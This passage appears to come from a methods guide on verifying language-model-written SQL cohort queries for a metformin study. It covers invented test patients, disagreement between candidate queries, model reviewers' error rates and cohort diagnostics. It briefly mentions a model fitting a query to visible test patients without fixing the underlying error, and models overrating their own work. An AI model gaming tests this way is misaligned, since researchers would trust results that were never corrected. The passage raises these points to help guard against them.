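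Back-translation is weakest when the translator makes the same mistake as the original model. A model that wrongly treats a filter on 201826 as covering all type 2 diabetes may write that filter and then describe it as "patients with type 2 diabetes". Using a different model reduces this risk, but two models can make the same mistake.

Even an accurate paraphrase of a query can also fail to reveal an error. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets". A flawed query collects the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then keeps the names that appear in both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, it returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets. Most people would describe the flawed query and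 the correct one in the same words. Zhong and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect non-experts to recognise a complex query from a paraphrase.

### Whether people notice a wrong query

Code lists and translations help only if the reader notices the problem. Ipeirotis and Zheng tested 20 people who already knew SQL. Half wrote queries by hand, and half used a commercial system, built on GPT-4o, that showed them the generated SQL and let them edit it. System users were 31% faster but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the others. With so few participants, this 18-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points when one session in which the system kept timing out is excluded.

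The 46% is worrying even without the comparison. These users could read and change every query, yet more than half of their answers were wrong. Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran and returned a plausible table. Users' positive remarks while they worked did not reliably predict a correct answer. Each task also came with hints about the right columns, which a researcher with a new question would not have. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so a current system would make fewer errors, but users wouldn't necessarily catch more of those that remained.

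Explanations of a query do not always help people correct it. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) reports an experiment in which 26 people tried to repair incorrect generated queries. They succeeded 55% of the time when they edited the SQL directly, 56% with a step-by-step explanation, 60% with a diagram and 53% with a chatbot. The differences were not statistically significant. On hard queries, the average success rate was 30%.

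A later tool, SQLucid, did better. It highlights how each part of the explanation relates to the query and lets users edit the explanation directly. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that 30 people completed 85% of their tasks correctly with it, compared with 67% and 56% for two older tools. Back-translation may work better when each sentence is visibly linked to the SQL it describes, but SQLucid combined several features, and any of them may have caused the improvement.

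A strong model can help people fix a query once they know it is wrong. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people deliberately difficult queries to fix. Participants completed 32 of 43 tasks (74%) within the time limit with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 and a search engine, and 5 of 16 (31%) with only the search engine. A completed task does not necessarily mean a correct fix, and each person did only one task without the model, so Sullivan and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

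The participants in both repair experiments knew there was an error to find. A researcher reviewing a cohort query doesn't know whether the query has one, and would probably miss more errors. Judging a specific case may be easier than judging the SQL or a description of it.

### Too weak and too strong

Software engineers have studied how to check whether a formal specification matches what someone wants. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Only the user can settle whether a specification is right, so engineers look for examples the user can judge.

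A software specification is often a separate set of conditions that a program's inputs and results must meet. It's too strong if it rejects correct behaviour, and too weak if it accepts incorrect behaviour. Likewise, a cohort query is too strong if it leaves out patients the researcher wants, and too weak if it includes patients the researcher doesn't want.

A specification can be too strong and too weak at once. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small program that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification that required the input to fall between "A" and "z" in the computer's character order, which was too strong because the program also handles characters outside that range, such as "+" and "~". The specification guaranteed only that a lower-case letter would become some upper-case letter, which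 was too weak because it would allow "a" to become "Q". A formal verifier still accepted the specification because nothing in it contradicted the program.

A specification is too strong if it rejects a correct case, such as "+", and too weak if it accepts an incorrect one, such as "a" becoming "Q", so checking for both faults requires both kinds of example.

Testing only one direction can be very misleading. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The Asan query for type 2 diabetes had the same weakness, returning no wrong patients but missing 97% of the right ones.

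To measure how common such problems are, Misu and colleagues tested 14,934 specifications that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by language models. They checked each one against five correct results and several altered versions of those results. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct results and also rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. Nearly a quarter had no condition on the result at all, so a specification can pass a formal check and still contain very little of what its author meant. The 35.6% is approximate, because the automatic verdict matched two human raters' joint judgement on only 67 of 100 specifications.

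The form of a test also affects how much it catches. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), models wrote conditions that a program's result must satisfy. Conditions that checked only the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number, caught 27% of the faulty programs on average. Conditions that required part of the result to equal an exact value caught 89%. A cohort test should likewise give the exact index date the researcher expects as well as whether the patient belongs, because a query that selects the right patient on the wrong date would pass a test of membership alone.

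### Eight invented patients

For the metformin study, the tests can be a handful of invented patients in an OMOP database that otherwise contains only the real vocabulary tables. Each patient needs rows for the person, the period their records cover, their diagnoses and their drugs. If the period row is missing, the query will exclude the patient whatever else the record contains.

The flawed query in this example has three faults. It matches only the parent code for type 2 diabetes. It uses the `ABS` condition above and takes the earliest metformin date in that window as the index date. It also doesn't check for other diabetes drugs on that date.

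All eight patients are 40 years old and have five years of records before day 0, the date of their first type 2 diabetes diagnosis. The diagnosis is recorded once, under the parent code unless the table gives another. Metformin dates are when the drug was dispensed, and the date after "in" is the index date.

| Patient | What the record contains | Intended answer | Flawed query |
|---|---|---|---|
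| A | First metformin on day 0 | In, day 0 | In, day 0 |
| B | First metformin on day 90 | In, day 90 | Out |
| C | First metformin on day 91 | Out | Out |
| D | First metformin 80 days before diagnosis, refill on day 10 | Out | In, 80 days before diagnosis |
| E | "Type 2 diabetes mellitus without complication" as the only diagnosis code, first metformin on day 5 | In, day 5 | Out |
| F | Gestational diabetes four years ago, not pregnant now, first metformin on day 7 | In, day 7 | In, day 7 |
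| G | Metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, no diabetes diagnosis | Out | Out |
| H | First metformin and glipizide, another diabetes drug, both on day 0 | Out | In, day 0 |

The flawed query and the intended one each select four people, but they share only A and F. The flawed query misses B and E because it is too strong, and wrongly selects D and H because it is too weak. It has to include the descendants and day 90, and exclude people who took metformin before diagnosis or started it with another diabetes drug.

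The other four patients test for faults that this query doesn't have. Patient A would expose a query that required two diagnosis codes or began the window on the day after diagnosis, F would expose one that excluded anyone who had ever had gestational diabetes, and G would expose one that accepted a diagnosis *or* metformin.

A query can also pass a test for the wrong reason. One that selects nobody gets C, D, G and H right, which is half the table. Misu and colleagues found an extreme case with Houdini, an older tool that builds specifications from templates. The verifier accepted more specifications from Houdini than from any other method they tested, but 90.7% of those with a condition on the result also had input requirements that no valid input could meet, which left the verifier no inputs to check. Testing patients in pairs that differ in one fact addresses this problem. B and C differ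 by one day, so a query that includes B and excludes C must have that limit right.

### Finding patients on whom two queries disagree

A program can find some of the tests for the researcher. If a model writes several queries from the same intent statement, the program can search for an invented patient whom some queries select and others leave out. The disagreement reveals a choice that at least one query handles incorrectly or that the intent statement leaves open.

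Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a system called TiCoder that does this for ordinary programs. It generates several candidate programs and a set of possible tests, then ranks the tests by how evenly they split the candidates:

Score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

Suppose there are eight candidate queries. A patient whom four select and four leave out scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the researcher's answer about whether to include that patient removes half the candidates either way. A patient whom seven select and one leaves out scores 1 ÷ 7, or about 0.14. A patient whom all eight select or all eight leave out scores 0 and can't help the researcher choose between the queries.

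Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach with 15 programmers. For each task, participants saw up to five candidate programs, only one of which was correct, and had to decide which, if any, was right. Without tests, they answered correctly 40% of the time. When they first approved or rejected two proposed tests, which removed some of the wrong programs, they answered correctly 84% of the time and found the work less demanding. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring whether people can tell right code from wrong, although the tasks were short Python functions and the model was GPT-3.5.

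In a third version, participants had to supply the expected result themselves, and their success rate was 64%, not significantly better than with no tests. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. Proposing an answer seems to prevent this kind of slip, but people might have accepted 3 just as readily had it been proposed, so a proposal from the model could also lead a researcher to approve a mistake.

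Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to SQL with people who had never used SQL. Their system, APEL, starts with up to 16 different queries for each question. It generates large random databases, keeps one on which the most likely queries give different results, and then deletes records while keeping the disagreement informative. The user sees the question, a tiny database and several possible answers, but no SQL.

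Eleven students without programming degrees worked through 240 questions this way, using databases that averaged about eight records. Their answers led to the correct query 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the model's first choice. The benchmark's original queries, written by database experts, were also correct 75% of the time, since Zhong and colleagues had to fix 61 of the 240. Individual students chose the right answer only 72% of the time, so the system combined answers from several people and gave more weight to those who seemed reliable. A researcher working alone needs a "not sure" option, because one wrong answer can remove the correct query from the list and there are no other people's answers to offset it.

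The same steps could work for the metformin study:

1. Have two or more models each write a query from the approved intent statement.
2. Generate many invented patients with events close to the limits, such as 0, 90, 91 and 365 days.
3. Run every query on them and keep the patients on whom the queries differ most evenly.
4. Delete records from each patient for as long as the disagreement remains.
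5. Show the researcher the result as a short timeline and ask for "in", "out" or "not sure", and for the index date if the patient is in.
6. Save the answer as a permanent test, and add the rule behind it to the intent statement if it was missing.

For example, one model might write the `ABS` condition and another might require metformin between day 0 and day 90. The two queries would disagree about Patient D. They would still disagree without the refill on day 10, so step 4 would delete it and leave only metformin and a diagnosis 80 days later. Someone who can't read SQL could then decide whether that person started metformin after being diagnosed.

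Invented data can also reveal differences between queries that don't show up on a large real database. In *SynSQL*, Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) had models create small test databases from the question and the table layout alone. They counted a query as correct only if its results matched the reference query's on both the original database and the new one. The measured accuracy of ten systems fell by 3 to 14 points. GPT-5.4 had one of the largest falls, from 40% to about 26% on a benchmark of complex business databases. Some of the rejected queries had matched the reference on the original data only by coincidence.

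### Where the tests fall short

Passing every test means only that nobody has found a difference. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) describes a system that compares mathematical planning models with correct versions. The system reports a difference only when an example or a failed run proves it, reports agreement only when it has a proof, and labels every other case "unknown". By this standard, a cohort query that has passed its tests is also "unknown".

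The eight patients leave several rules untested. None of them is 17, pregnant or diagnosed with type 1 diabetes, so a query without those exclusions would still get all eight right. Writing a pair of patients for each rule in the intent statement would close most of these gaps. Checking where queries disagree can reveal others, but only if at least one query gets the rule right. If every model produces a query with the same wrong definition of "newly diagnosed", comparing the queries won't reveal the error. In the APEL study, the correct query was among the candidates for 88% of the questions, and further questioning could not recover it for the other 12%.

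Test patients are also a poor way to find relevant codes that are missing from the approved set. A program can create otherwise identical patients, one for each code in the set, and this would catch a query that had dropped any of them. But it can't create a patient for a code that isn't in the set. Invented records also tend to be tidier than real ones, so the tests won't show how the query handles HbA1c in the other unit unless someone adds a patient with it.

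The expected answers should come from a source other than the model that wrote the query. Tian and Zhang warn that tests written by a language model can contain errors, which then spread into the repaired query. In one TiCoder task, both proposed tests had the wrong expected result. The participants asked to approve or reject them noticed the errors, but those tests were about letters and underscores. It is harder for a clinician to decide whether an early refill breaks a washout rule.

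A researcher can send failed tests back to the model and let it revise the query until they all pass. Misu and colleagues found that this kind of feedback can help. On the easier of two benchmarks, when coding agents could see how well a draft specification scored on one set of tests, the share of adequate specifications on a second, hidden set rose from 60% to 75% for OpenAI's Codex and from 52% to 62% for Claude Code. A researcher should also hide some test patients from the model, because a model that sees patient D could write a rule that removes D without correcting the date window. A hidden patient who took metformin 30 days before diagnosis would show whether the model had fixed the window.

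## Using language models to check the query

A language model can read a query, its codes and the intent statement in seconds. A researcher could have one model review a finished query. They could also have several models write the query separately, or give one model the same request in different words, and compare the results. All three methods work by finding mismatches, so they are useful only if most errors cause one. The review should happen in a separate conversation from the one that produced the query, since models tend to overrate their own work.

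### An audit of a human-built library

In *Evaluating the OHDSI Phenotype library concept sets using Large Language Models*, Dymshyts, Swerdel and colleagues used GPT-4o to check a public collection of 584 cohort definitions containing 1,828 code sets. They expanded each set into its source codes and kept those that made up at least 2% of the set's records, which left 11,855 code-set pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o received the set's name, the code and the code's official name. It gave reasons for and against including the code, then answered true or false.

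GPT-4o flagged 912 codes, or 7.7%, in 200 of the definitions. A clinician reviewed a random 100 of the codes it had accepted and 100 of those it had flagged, and agreed with all the acceptances but only 57 of the flags. The clinician could not judge the other 43 because the set's name did not make clear what its author wanted. For example, a set called "Myalgia", meaning muscle pain, contained a code for narrowed leg arteries that cause pain on walking. That code belongs only if the set covers causes of muscle pain and not just the symptom.

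Some flags exposed errors that a person could easily miss. The set "HIV drugs" contained Paxlovid, a treatment for COVID-19. One of Paxlovid's two ingredients, ritonavir, is also an HIV drug, which is probably why the set included it. Pills that combine metformin with another drug can enter a metformin set in the same way.

Other flags were mistakes. GPT-4o rejected "Posterior cyclitis" from a set of codes for anterior and intermediate uveitis (inflammation of the front and middle of the eye) because the name contains "posterior", but posterior cyclitis is a form of intermediate uveitis. A system that deleted every flagged code would remove some correct ones.

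The perfect score on acceptances is encouraging, although a sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. The audit also tests only for extra codes, because GPT-4o received only codes already in the set and so couldn't report missing ones. A type 2 diabetes set that held only the parent code would pass, because that code belongs in the set.

### Misses and false alarms

Judging a whole query is harder than judging one code. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 2,018 queries that earlier systems had written for BIRD questions, of which 1,019 were correct and 999 were wrong. They asked six models to judge whether each query was correct. The models averaged 75.2% accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for best at 76.8%, but they made very different errors.

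| Model | Wrong queries it missed | Right queries it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.7% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | 13.8% |

About half the queries in the benchmark are wrong. When errors are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 queries are wrong. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would flag 85 of those 100 and about 280 of the 900 correct ones. More than three quarters of its flags would be false alarms, and a researcher might reasonably stop reading them.

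Newer models raise far fewer false alarms. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined the model reviewer in a system that a company uses to generate test questions about its customer data. They labelled 234 queries by hand, most of which the existing reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, had flagged, and found that 192 were right and 42 were wrong.

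| Model | Wrong queries it missed | Right queries it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 36% | 1.6% |

The miss rate for Opus is calculated from its other published scores. It is probably higher than the rate for ordinary errors, because the test used disputed queries that had already passed earlier checks. On 200 randomly chosen queries, Opus agreed with the human labels much more closely. Still, a flag from a strong model is better evidence of an error than the absence of a flag is evidence that the query is correct.

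In two thirds of its false alarms, GPT-4o-mini flagged the query for including invalid grades. Its prompt contained the first ten rows of the query's results, and one column held grades such as "E" and "z". These were legitimate codes, and the question had not asked to exclude them. In a hospital database, a reviewer might make the same mistake with an HbA1c of 60, which is a plausible value for a patient with diabetes on one of the test's two scales.

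Removing the sample rows from the prompt cut false alarms from 77% to 7% but raised misses from 14% to 60%. Telling the model to flag only breaches of a stated rule had a similar effect, with 7% false alarms and 74% misses. For this weak model, changing the prompt mostly replaced false alarms with misses.

The rates also changed with the database. On a set of financial questions from BIRD, false alarms rose from 4.7% to 17.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 1.6% to 7.5% for Opus, so a research group can't assume that a published error rate applies to its own records. The models also flagged 65 of the 106 expert-written reference queries between them in the same test, and Liu, Wu and Fang judged 27 of those to be wrong.

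### Which errors a model can recognise

*NL2SQL-BUGs* also measured whether a model could name what was wrong with a query. The middle column below gives a rough equivalent in a cohort definition.

| Error in the query | In a cohort definition | Best of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| A stated condition is missing | A missing exclusion | 71% |
| A value is wrong | A wrong diagnosis or drug name | 49% |
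| An extra condition is present | An invented rule | 31% |
| A comparison is wrong | "More than" in place of "at least" | 25% |
| A necessary but unstated condition is missing | No check for blank laboratory values | 14% |
| Repeated rows are handled wrongly | Records counted as patients | 7% |

These figures understate how often the models noticed a wrong query, because a model can notice one without naming the right error. Current models would also do better. The ranking is still useful. The models did best when the query plainly ignored words in the question, and worst when they had to know something about the data, such as that a table can list one patient many times.

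*SQLens* (2025) divides the work similarly. It checks the query against the database to find errors in structure and values, and uses a language model to find mismatches between the query's logic and the question.

### What agreement between models is worth

If two models write the query separately from the same intent statement and select the same patients, their agreement is evidence that both queries are right only if the models make different mistakes. *ReToolSQL* (2026) gives the usual argument for relying on agreement, which is that wrong queries tend to produce many different results while right ones produce the same result.

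Suppose each of two models is wrong on 20 of 100 queries. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 (20% of 20). If their errors are fully shared, both will be wrong on the same 20, and comparing their queries will reveal none of these errors.

Measurements of AI agents on other tasks fall between these extremes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes two agents running on the same model, one of which failed 39.4% of its tasks and the other 37.2%. Independent failures would have coincided on 14.6% of tasks, but both agents failed on 36.3%. Agents from different vendors overlapped less. Even in the least related pair, though, the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times higher when the other had failed. Applied to the example, that relationship gives the middle row of this table:

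| Relationship between errors | Both right | One wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Same as the least related pair of agents | 73 | 14 | 13 |
| Fully shared | 80 | 0 | 20 |

In the middle row, the second model is right in only about 7 of the 20 cases where the first model is wrong. The comparison would expose those 7 errors. It would expose 16 if the two models' errors were independent.

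If both queries are wrong, they may still differ, which would reveal a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Identical errors may be less common in queries, which can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. But if both models leave out the descendants of type 2 diabetes, comparing their queries won't reveal the omission.

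The system that Liu, Wu and Fang audited accepts a query only when at least two of three models return the same result, in some cases after a debate. An estimated 90.6% of the accepted queries were faithful to the question, so roughly one in eleven was not. Requiring more models to agree leaves more queries for people to check. In *SALUS* (2026), four leading models wrote queries independently, and all four agreed on only 50.3% of questions.

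Having the same model write the query several times and checking whether the results agree is an even weaker check. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 questions, then scored each method of checking by how often it ranked a right query above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Agreement among the eight queries scored between 0.61 and 0.68. A separate model that reviewed the query scored between 0.72 and 0.78, and two such reviewers from different companies together scored 0.82.

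Agreement across repeated attempts was least informative on simple queries, because GPT-4o-mini often wrote the same wrong query every time. But GPT-4o, used as a separate reviewer, was weak on queries that group records, such as those requiring two diagnoses, where it scored only 0.61.

The benefit of adding more models shrinks quickly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites Kohli's finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

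Adding a weak reviewer to a strong one can make the results worse. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini disagreed in Liu, Wu and Fang's test, GPT-5.4-mini was right 142 times out of 154. Combining three competent reviewers was more useful. All three agreed on 89.7% of the queries, so a person could examine just the remaining tenth. This doesn't help with queries on which all three are wrong.

### When models share a misreading

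Two models can agree because both use a definition the researcher does not share. In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) used two reviewers to identify diarrhoea caused by a drug for Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder. Both reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6, one prompted as a text-analysis expert and the other as a stomach and bowel specialist. The researchers compared the reviewers' answers with expert labels, each covering one patient in one period.

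| Reviewers' answers | Matched the expert label |
|---|---|
| Both "no" | 113 of 134 (84.3%) |
| One "yes", one "no" | 8 of 11 (72.7%) |
| Both "yes" | 23 of 44 (52.3%) |

Agreement on "yes" was the least reliable result. Palacios and colleagues attribute this mainly to both reviewers counting diarrhoea that the experts considered too mild. "Yes" was also the rarer label, which makes it harder to get right. The study has few cases, covers reading notes rather than writing queries, and is a weak test of independence because both reviewers were the same model with different prompts. But a cohort query can fail in the same way if every reviewer accepts one diagnosis code as proof of disease when the researcher wanted two.

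Recent models also tend to resolve ambiguous database questions the same way as one another. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* reports 17 BIRD questions on which four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, all chose a different reading from the reference query. One question asks how many patients with a normal level of a liver enzyme are male. The reference query counts 1,924 laboratory records, whereas the models counted 45 patients. Most researchers would agree with the models here. But the models agree with each other because they share a convention, and they would still all have counted patients if the researcher had wanted records.

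Shared errors predate language models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working separately wrote programs that failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read an ambiguous specification the same way.

Repeated attempts by a model usually don't reveal the second reading of an ambiguous request. In a test on 55 such requests, five attempts by the same model produced both readings for at most 14. When the prompt asked for assumptions and alternative interpretations, a single Sonnet response per request gave both readings for 34. Researchers who want to find ambiguities are therefore better off asking for them directly.

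### Rewording the request

Researchers can also give one model two versions of a request that mean the same thing. If the queries select different patients, at least one of them is wrong. For the metformin study, one version could require the first metformin "no more than 90 days after diagnosis", and the other a diagnosis "no more than 90 days before the first metformin". The model might write a query that counts days in both directions for one version but not the other. The wording needs care, because "within 90 days of diagnosis" would not be equivalent.

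In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested two phrasings of questions about the records of 183 breast-screening and cancer patients. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave matching answers to both phrasings in 97.3% of cases. In 0.96% of all responses, one phrasing led to the right answer and the other to a clinically significant error. Asking the question both ways would have exposed those errors. This study also tested reading records, and cohort queries may be more sensitive to wording. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), rewording lowers accuracy most for queries that join many tables or contain other queries, as most cohort definitions do.

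However, consistent answers are weak evidence that the answers are correct. The Finnish study included a simple text-matching program for comparison, which gave the same answer to both phrasings every time but was right 45.4% of the time.

A more demanding version of the test changes the request in a way that should have a known effect. Shortening the metformin window from 90 days to 30 should never add a patient, so if anyone appears only in the 30-day cohort, one of the queries is wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a detector by Yang and colleagues that uses tests of this general kind and had an F1 between 69% and 83% for finding faulty queries. The window test would still miss the error in the parent-only query, because both versions would omit the same descendants and the 30-day cohort would still be a subset of the 90-day cohort.

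### What to give a model reviewer

The written intent matters most, because without it the reviewer can only judge a query against a guess at what the researcher wants. In Dymshyts and colleagues' audit, a sentence stating the scope of each code set might have settled many of the 43 undecided flags. Richardson found a smaller effect of the same kind. Adding BIRD's notes on what the terms in a question mean raised GPT-4o-mini's reviewing score from 0.69 to 0.72, while adding only the database layout made almost no difference.

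For the metformin study, the reviewer could receive:

- the approved intent statement, with the scope of each code set and the research group's standing defaults
- the SQL and the database layout, without the writing model's explanation or its rating of the query
- the expanded list of codes with their official names, and the most common candidates that the researcher left out

The prompt should ask the reviewer to quote the SQL that implements each sentence of the statement, then the sentence that justifies each condition in the SQL. The reviewer needs a third answer besides "matches" and "does not match" for cases the statement doesn't settle. The researcher resolves those cases by amending the statement before anyone changes the query.

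A model reviewer is good at finding codes that clearly fall outside the written scope, stated rules that the query omits, and phrases that can be read two ways. Running the query on invented patients is a more reliable way to check exact date limits, repeated records and thresholds. Finding missing and nonexistent codes still requires searches and lookups in the vocabulary.

Before relying on a reviewer, the research group can test it on queries to the group's own database. Someone copies several queries that experts have checked, plants one error in each copy, such as a deleted exclusion for type 1 diabetes or a reversed date window, and mixes the copies with the originals. The group can then calculate the reviewer's miss rate and false-alarm rate from its verdicts. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test should also include faulty queries that models have written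 for the group. The group should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the database changes.

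## Reading the results for signs of error

After a query has run on real records, a researcher can check the group it selected without opening anyone's record. Counts, rates and dates for the whole group can expose errors that tests on invented patients miss, such as omitting a common code. *CohortDiagnostics* (Rao, Shoaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes OHDSI software that produces these summaries from any OMOP database. The software exports no individual records and withholds very small counts, so hospitals and insurers can share the results with outside researchers.

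### Deciding what to expect

Rao and colleagues begin with a written description of the disease's usual symptoms, tests, treatment and risk factors. Writing it before seeing any results helps, because people can find an explanation for almost any number afterwards.

For the metformin study, the intent statement fixes some of the results exactly. Others are only clinical estimates.

| Summary of the returned group | Expectation | What a different result might mean |
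|---|---|---|
| Days from diagnosis to first metformin | Always 0 to 90 | Negative values: the window runs in both directions |
| Diabetes drugs in the 365 days before the index date | None | The washout rule is wrong, or its drug list is incomplete |
| Days of records before diagnosis | At least 365 | The query lacks the rule or counts from the wrong date |
| Diagnosis codes on the diagnosis date | Several, with "without complication" among the most common | Only one code: the query omits descendants |
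| Patients removed by the type 1 diabetes rule | A small share | Nobody removed: the rule's codes may match nothing |
| New patients each year | A fairly steady rate | A sudden jump: the code set may cover only one coding system |

The exact checks work only if they don't reuse the query's code sets. If the list of diabetes drugs lacks glipizide, a search for earlier drugs that uses the same list will miss it too. CohortDiagnostics avoids this problem by summarising every diagnosis, drug and test in the patients' records.

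### Patients lost at each rule

A rule that removes far more or fewer people than expected may contain an error. *Generating Reliable and Responsive Observational Evidence* (Ostropolets, 2023) reports that, in the master version from the nine-team experiment, 570,664 people started a GLP-1 drug. Of these, 55.3% had the required year of earlier records, and 75.4% had a type 2 diabetes diagnosis in the year before. A researcher who expected nearly all of them to have diabetes would want to know why about a quarter had no such diagnosis. Some may have taken the drug to lose weight, and others may have had no diabetes visit that year, but the code set could also be incomplete.

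The number of people who failed the rule against taking a GLP-1 drug in the previous year, 7,419, also looks odd. The query took each person's first GLP-1 drug, so nobody should have failed that rule. Perhaps "first" meant the first within the study period, which would let in people who had started shortly before it. The rule removed them, so they did no harm here, but a query without the rule would have counted them as new users.

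A rule that removes nobody deserves as much attention as one that removes nearly everyone, although some rules correctly remove few people. The pregnancy rule removed only 0.8% of people, which is plausible for this group. It also helps to count both how many people meet each rule by itself, as Ostropolets did, and how many remain after each step. In the second count, a broken rule near the end can look harmless because earlier rules have already removed most of the patients it should have caught.

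### The codes that bring people in

CohortDiagnostics lists the codes recorded on the day each patient entered the cohort. For the parent-only diabetes query, the list would contain only one code, which suggests an error because clinicians use many codes for diabetes.

Rao and colleagues applied this check to a definition of lupus, an autoimmune disease, in ten databases. Patients entered on their first lupus diagnosis, related symptom or treatment, if a diagnosis followed within 90 days. A substantial share entered through a symptom or treatment, so entry at the diagnosis code would have given them a later index date.

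They also note that all the entry codes were related to lupus, and take this as a sign that the cohort had no false positives. This is weak evidence, because people could enter the cohort only through codes on the definition's own list. An earlier study assessed the same definition in the same databases, using a statistical model in place of chart review, and found a PPV between 24.4% and 74%. So even in the best database, about a quarter of the patients probably didn't have lupus, although they had entered through lupus-related codes.

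### Common codes missing from the set

A list of entry codes can't include a code that the query never searched for. PHOEBE, the OHDSI tool that suggested related codes in the GPT-4o studies, helps find these missing codes. It draws on 272 billion records from 22 data sources to show how often clinicians use each code. For any code in a set, it suggests others with similar names or nearby positions in the vocabularies, listing the most used first.

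To test it, Ostropolets used PHOEBE to build code sets for four conditions and compared them with sets from eMERGE, an American genetics network whose experts had spent up to eight months on a definition. The results for type 2 diabetes varied greatly between databases:

| Database | Patients, expert set | Patients, PHOEBE set | Later took a diabetes drug (expert, PHOEBE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University hospital records | 211,904 | 218,127 | 20%, 21% |
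| Medicaid insurance claims | 1,807,688 | 1,849,177 | 19%, 21% |
| Medicare supplemental insurance claims | 386,265 | 2,172,925 | 27%, 37% |

The expert set found nearly as many patients as the PHOEBE set in the first two databases, but in the third it missed 82% of the patients the PHOEBE set found. These extra patients don't look like false positives. About 39% of them later took a diabetes drug other than insulin, compared with 27% of those the expert set found. Treatment is an imperfect proxy for having the disease, since many people with type 2 diabetes manage it without drugs, but the higher treatment rate makes it unlikely that many of the extra patients were included by mistake.

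Missing codes can also shift dates without much changing the number of patients found. In the Medicaid data, the two sets found almost the same number of people with type 2 diabetes, but for 253,728 of them the PHOEBE set gave a different diagnosis date, typically 77 days earlier. A shift of that size matters in a study that gives patients only 90 days to start metformin. Ostropolets suggests that clinicians often use broad codes early in a disease, which is relevant to whether a code for unspecified diabetes should set the diagnosis date. The intent statement left that question open.

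A newer version of the tool, described in *PHOEBE 2.0* (Ostropolets, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2022), also looks for codes that belong to similar patients, even if the codes' names have nothing in common. It profiles the patients who receive each code by their age, sex, diagnoses in the 30 days before, treatment in the 30 days after, and hospital visits and deaths around that time. It then scores how similar two codes' profiles are, where 1 is a perfect match, and recommends codes that score at least 0.80.

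For angina, this method found "Chronic ischemic heart disease" and "Acute coronary artery occlusion not resulting in myocardial infarction", which the older version had missed. Together they account for more than 50 million records in the OHDSI network, so they are important to review, though not necessarily right to include. Ischaemic heart disease often causes angina, but many people with the disease have no chest pain. For type 2 diabetes, the suggestions include "Poisoning by antidiabetic agent" (0.87), which can happen to people with diabetes but is not the disease itself.

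### Rates by year, age and sex

Databases differ in size, so rates are easier to compare than counts. CohortDiagnostics calculates:

Incidence rate = new cases ÷ years of observation for everyone at risk × 1,000

In eight of the ten databases, the lupus definition produced between 0.51 and 1.24 new cases per 1,000 person-years. The rates in the French and German general-practice databases were well outside this range, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the definition may not suit those records. The earlier study independently supports this for the German database, which had the lowest PPV, 24.4%.

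The rate for women was about five times the rate for men, as expected. But rates peaked between 40 and 50, although lupus usually begins between 15 and 44. The definition may miss younger women who receive treatment without a diagnosis, or it may pick up older patients years after their disease began. Because the age pattern fits both explanations, it can prompt further investigation without identifying the fault.

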